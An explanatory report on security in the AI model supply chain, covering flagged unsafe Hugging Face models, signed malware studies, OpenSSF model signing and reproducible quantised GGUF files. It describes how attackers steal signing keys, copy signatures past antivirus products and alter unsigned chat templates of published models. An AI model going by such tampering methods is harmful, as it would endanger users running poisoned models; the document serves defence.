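Models that scanners flag as unsafe can still be popular. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code for 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe. They found references to 3,757 of them (22.1%) in more than 5,000 projects. One flagged model for classifying text sentiment had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 projects. None of the recurring patterns they identified in how Python code used the flagged models included a check of where the model came from.

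Nguyen and colleagues treat all the flagged models as vulnerable. But if 98% of these flags were wrong too, only about 340 of the models would be malicious, and the sentiment classifier might be harmless. The study is therefore better evidence that developers ignore scanner warnings than that they run malware. Ignoring warnings may even seem reasonable if most are false, but it also means missing the correct ones.

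Download counts are weak evidence of safety. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so an attacker could inflate the number. For this reason, CAMP had to filter out suspicious requests before updating its counts.

A CAMP-style warning about unknown files would be nearly useless on a hub, because almost every model would trigger it. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues counted 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Protect AI had scanned 1.4 million repositories by April, so only about 1% of the hub was that popular.

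Names have a different weakness, because an attacker can take over a trusted account or publish under a new name after the old one gets a bad reputation. The content under a name can also change, as when Mir2k replaced the templates of models that were already online. A reputation should therefore belong to one exact version of a model, identified by its hash, and each new version should start without one. For a similar reason, Google added a site to CAMP's list of trusted sites only after 90 days without any sign of malware, and kept checking it afterwards. Mir2k changed its templates within four days, but a more patient attacker could wait out any fixed period.

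### Malware with a valid digital signature

A digital signature lets a new file benefit from its publisher's reputation. To sign a Windows program, the publisher hashes it and encodes the hash with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the file hasn't changed. A certificate authority, a company that verifies identities, issues a certificate that links the public key to the publisher's name.

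Whether a file is signed is useful evidence, since most of the malware that CAMP encountered had no digital signature. But criminals can obtain signing keys too, as the attack on Bit9 showed. *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, 2017) studied how they do it. In a collection of 153,853 signed programs, it found 325 that at least 20 antivirus engines identified as malware. Of these, 189 had a digital signature that matched the file, made with a total of 111 certificates.

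| How criminals probably got to use the certificate | Certificates |
|---|---|
| Stole the key of a legitimate publisher | 72 |
| Posed as a real company to a certificate authority | 22 |
| Set up a shell company | 5 |
| Infected a developer's computer, so that the developer signed the malware unknowingly | 3 |
| Unclear | 9 |

The 20-engine requirement was strict. With a five-engine requirement, the researchers would have counted 1,136 malware samples instead of 325. The study is therefore better evidence of how criminals get certificates than of how often they get them.

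The other 136 samples had defective digital signatures. Somebody had probably copied most of these from other programs. A copied signature should fail verification, because its hash doesn't match the new file. But when Kim and colleagues copied signatures onto five known ransomware programs, 34 antivirus products failed to detect at least one altered file whose original they had recognised. The researchers think the products skipped or postponed scanning signed files without first checking the signatures properly.

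A certificate authority can revoke a stolen certificate, but often doesn't. At the time of the study, 109 of the 189 correctly signed samples still passed verification. When the authority does revoke a certificate, it has to estimate when the theft took place, because Windows still accepts programs signed before the revocation date. If the date is too late, some malware remains valid, and if it is too early, legitimate programs become invalid.

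The problem has since grown. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3.2 million signed malicious or unwanted programs for *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*. Certificate authorities had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates criminals had used to sign malware. Zhao and colleagues also found groups of certificates that the same applicant had obtained under identical or slightly altered names. If an authority revoked one, the criminals could use another. The researchers call this certificate polymorphism, because the criminals vary their identity much as polymorphic viruses vary their decryptors.

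### Signing a model

Model developers have had a common standard for digital signatures since 2025. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released model-signing software in April that year (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The signature format followed in June (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The software lists every file in the model with its hash, then signs the whole list. If someone later changes one letter of a model's chat template, the template's hash changes and verification fails.

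The standard lets signers use a certificate from an authority, a bare key with no name attached, or Sigstore, a service that links a digital signature to an online account. A valid signature from a bare key shows only that the same key signed this model and any earlier ones.

| What happens | Result of verification |
|---|---|
| Someone changes a file after the developer signs the model | Fails |
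| An attacker steals the developer's key and signs a malicious model | Succeeds |
| An attacker signs a malicious model with their own key | Succeeds, under the attacker's identity |
| An honest developer publishes a harmless model without signing it | Nothing to verify |

A valid digital signature proves that whoever controlled the key signed exactly these files. It doesn't prove that the files are harmless, and it identifies the developer only if the user can reliably link the key to a name. Mir2k could have signed its models before and after it changed the templates, and both versions would have passed signature verification.

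### Who signs and who checks

Some publishers have adopted the standard. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) adds that Google's hub Kaggle has integrated the standard.

Fewer people seem to check the signatures. To follow NVIDIA's instructions, a user has to install a tool, download the digital signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and run a command. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), checking a model on its way to the servers that run it is still a manual step. The software company Red Hat sells a product that can do this automatically, but only for workloads an administrator has marked.

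Signing only part of a model leaves another gap. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that developers commonly sign the weights but not the templates and settings, which people often edit later. An attacker can then alter a template without invalidating the signature. Signing everything and checking the signature each time the model runs would prevent this, but the paper reports that open hubs rarely do so.

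### When users run a different file

Many people who run language models at home load a quantised version instead of the files the developer signed. This version stores each weight in fewer bits and is usually made by somebody else. Quantisation changes almost every byte, so the developer's digital signature no longer applies. Whoever made the new version can sign it, but as Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, a dishonest person's signature would be just as valid.

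A user could instead repeat the quantisation and compare the hashes. Software developers already do something similar, and independent testers can rebuild over 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, and get identical files. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026 and found that none recorded enough information to reproduce its files this way. One reason is that the GGUF format has no field for describing the computer and software that made the file. These details matter because different systems round numbers slightly differently, so two honest people can get different files from the same weights.

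The problem looks fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight quantised files from four repositories. After they worked out two settings missing from the model pages, seven files matched exactly on the most common type of PC processor. They also found that one compiler setting removed the rounding differences between the systems they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

An exact match shows that nobody tampered with the file during quantisation, but any malicious content in the starting file would be in both copies. That file often comes from the same third party as the quantised version, so it could already contain an altered chat template. The user would also have to compare the template with the original developer's. Developers could spare users most of this work by publishing and signing their own quantised versions.
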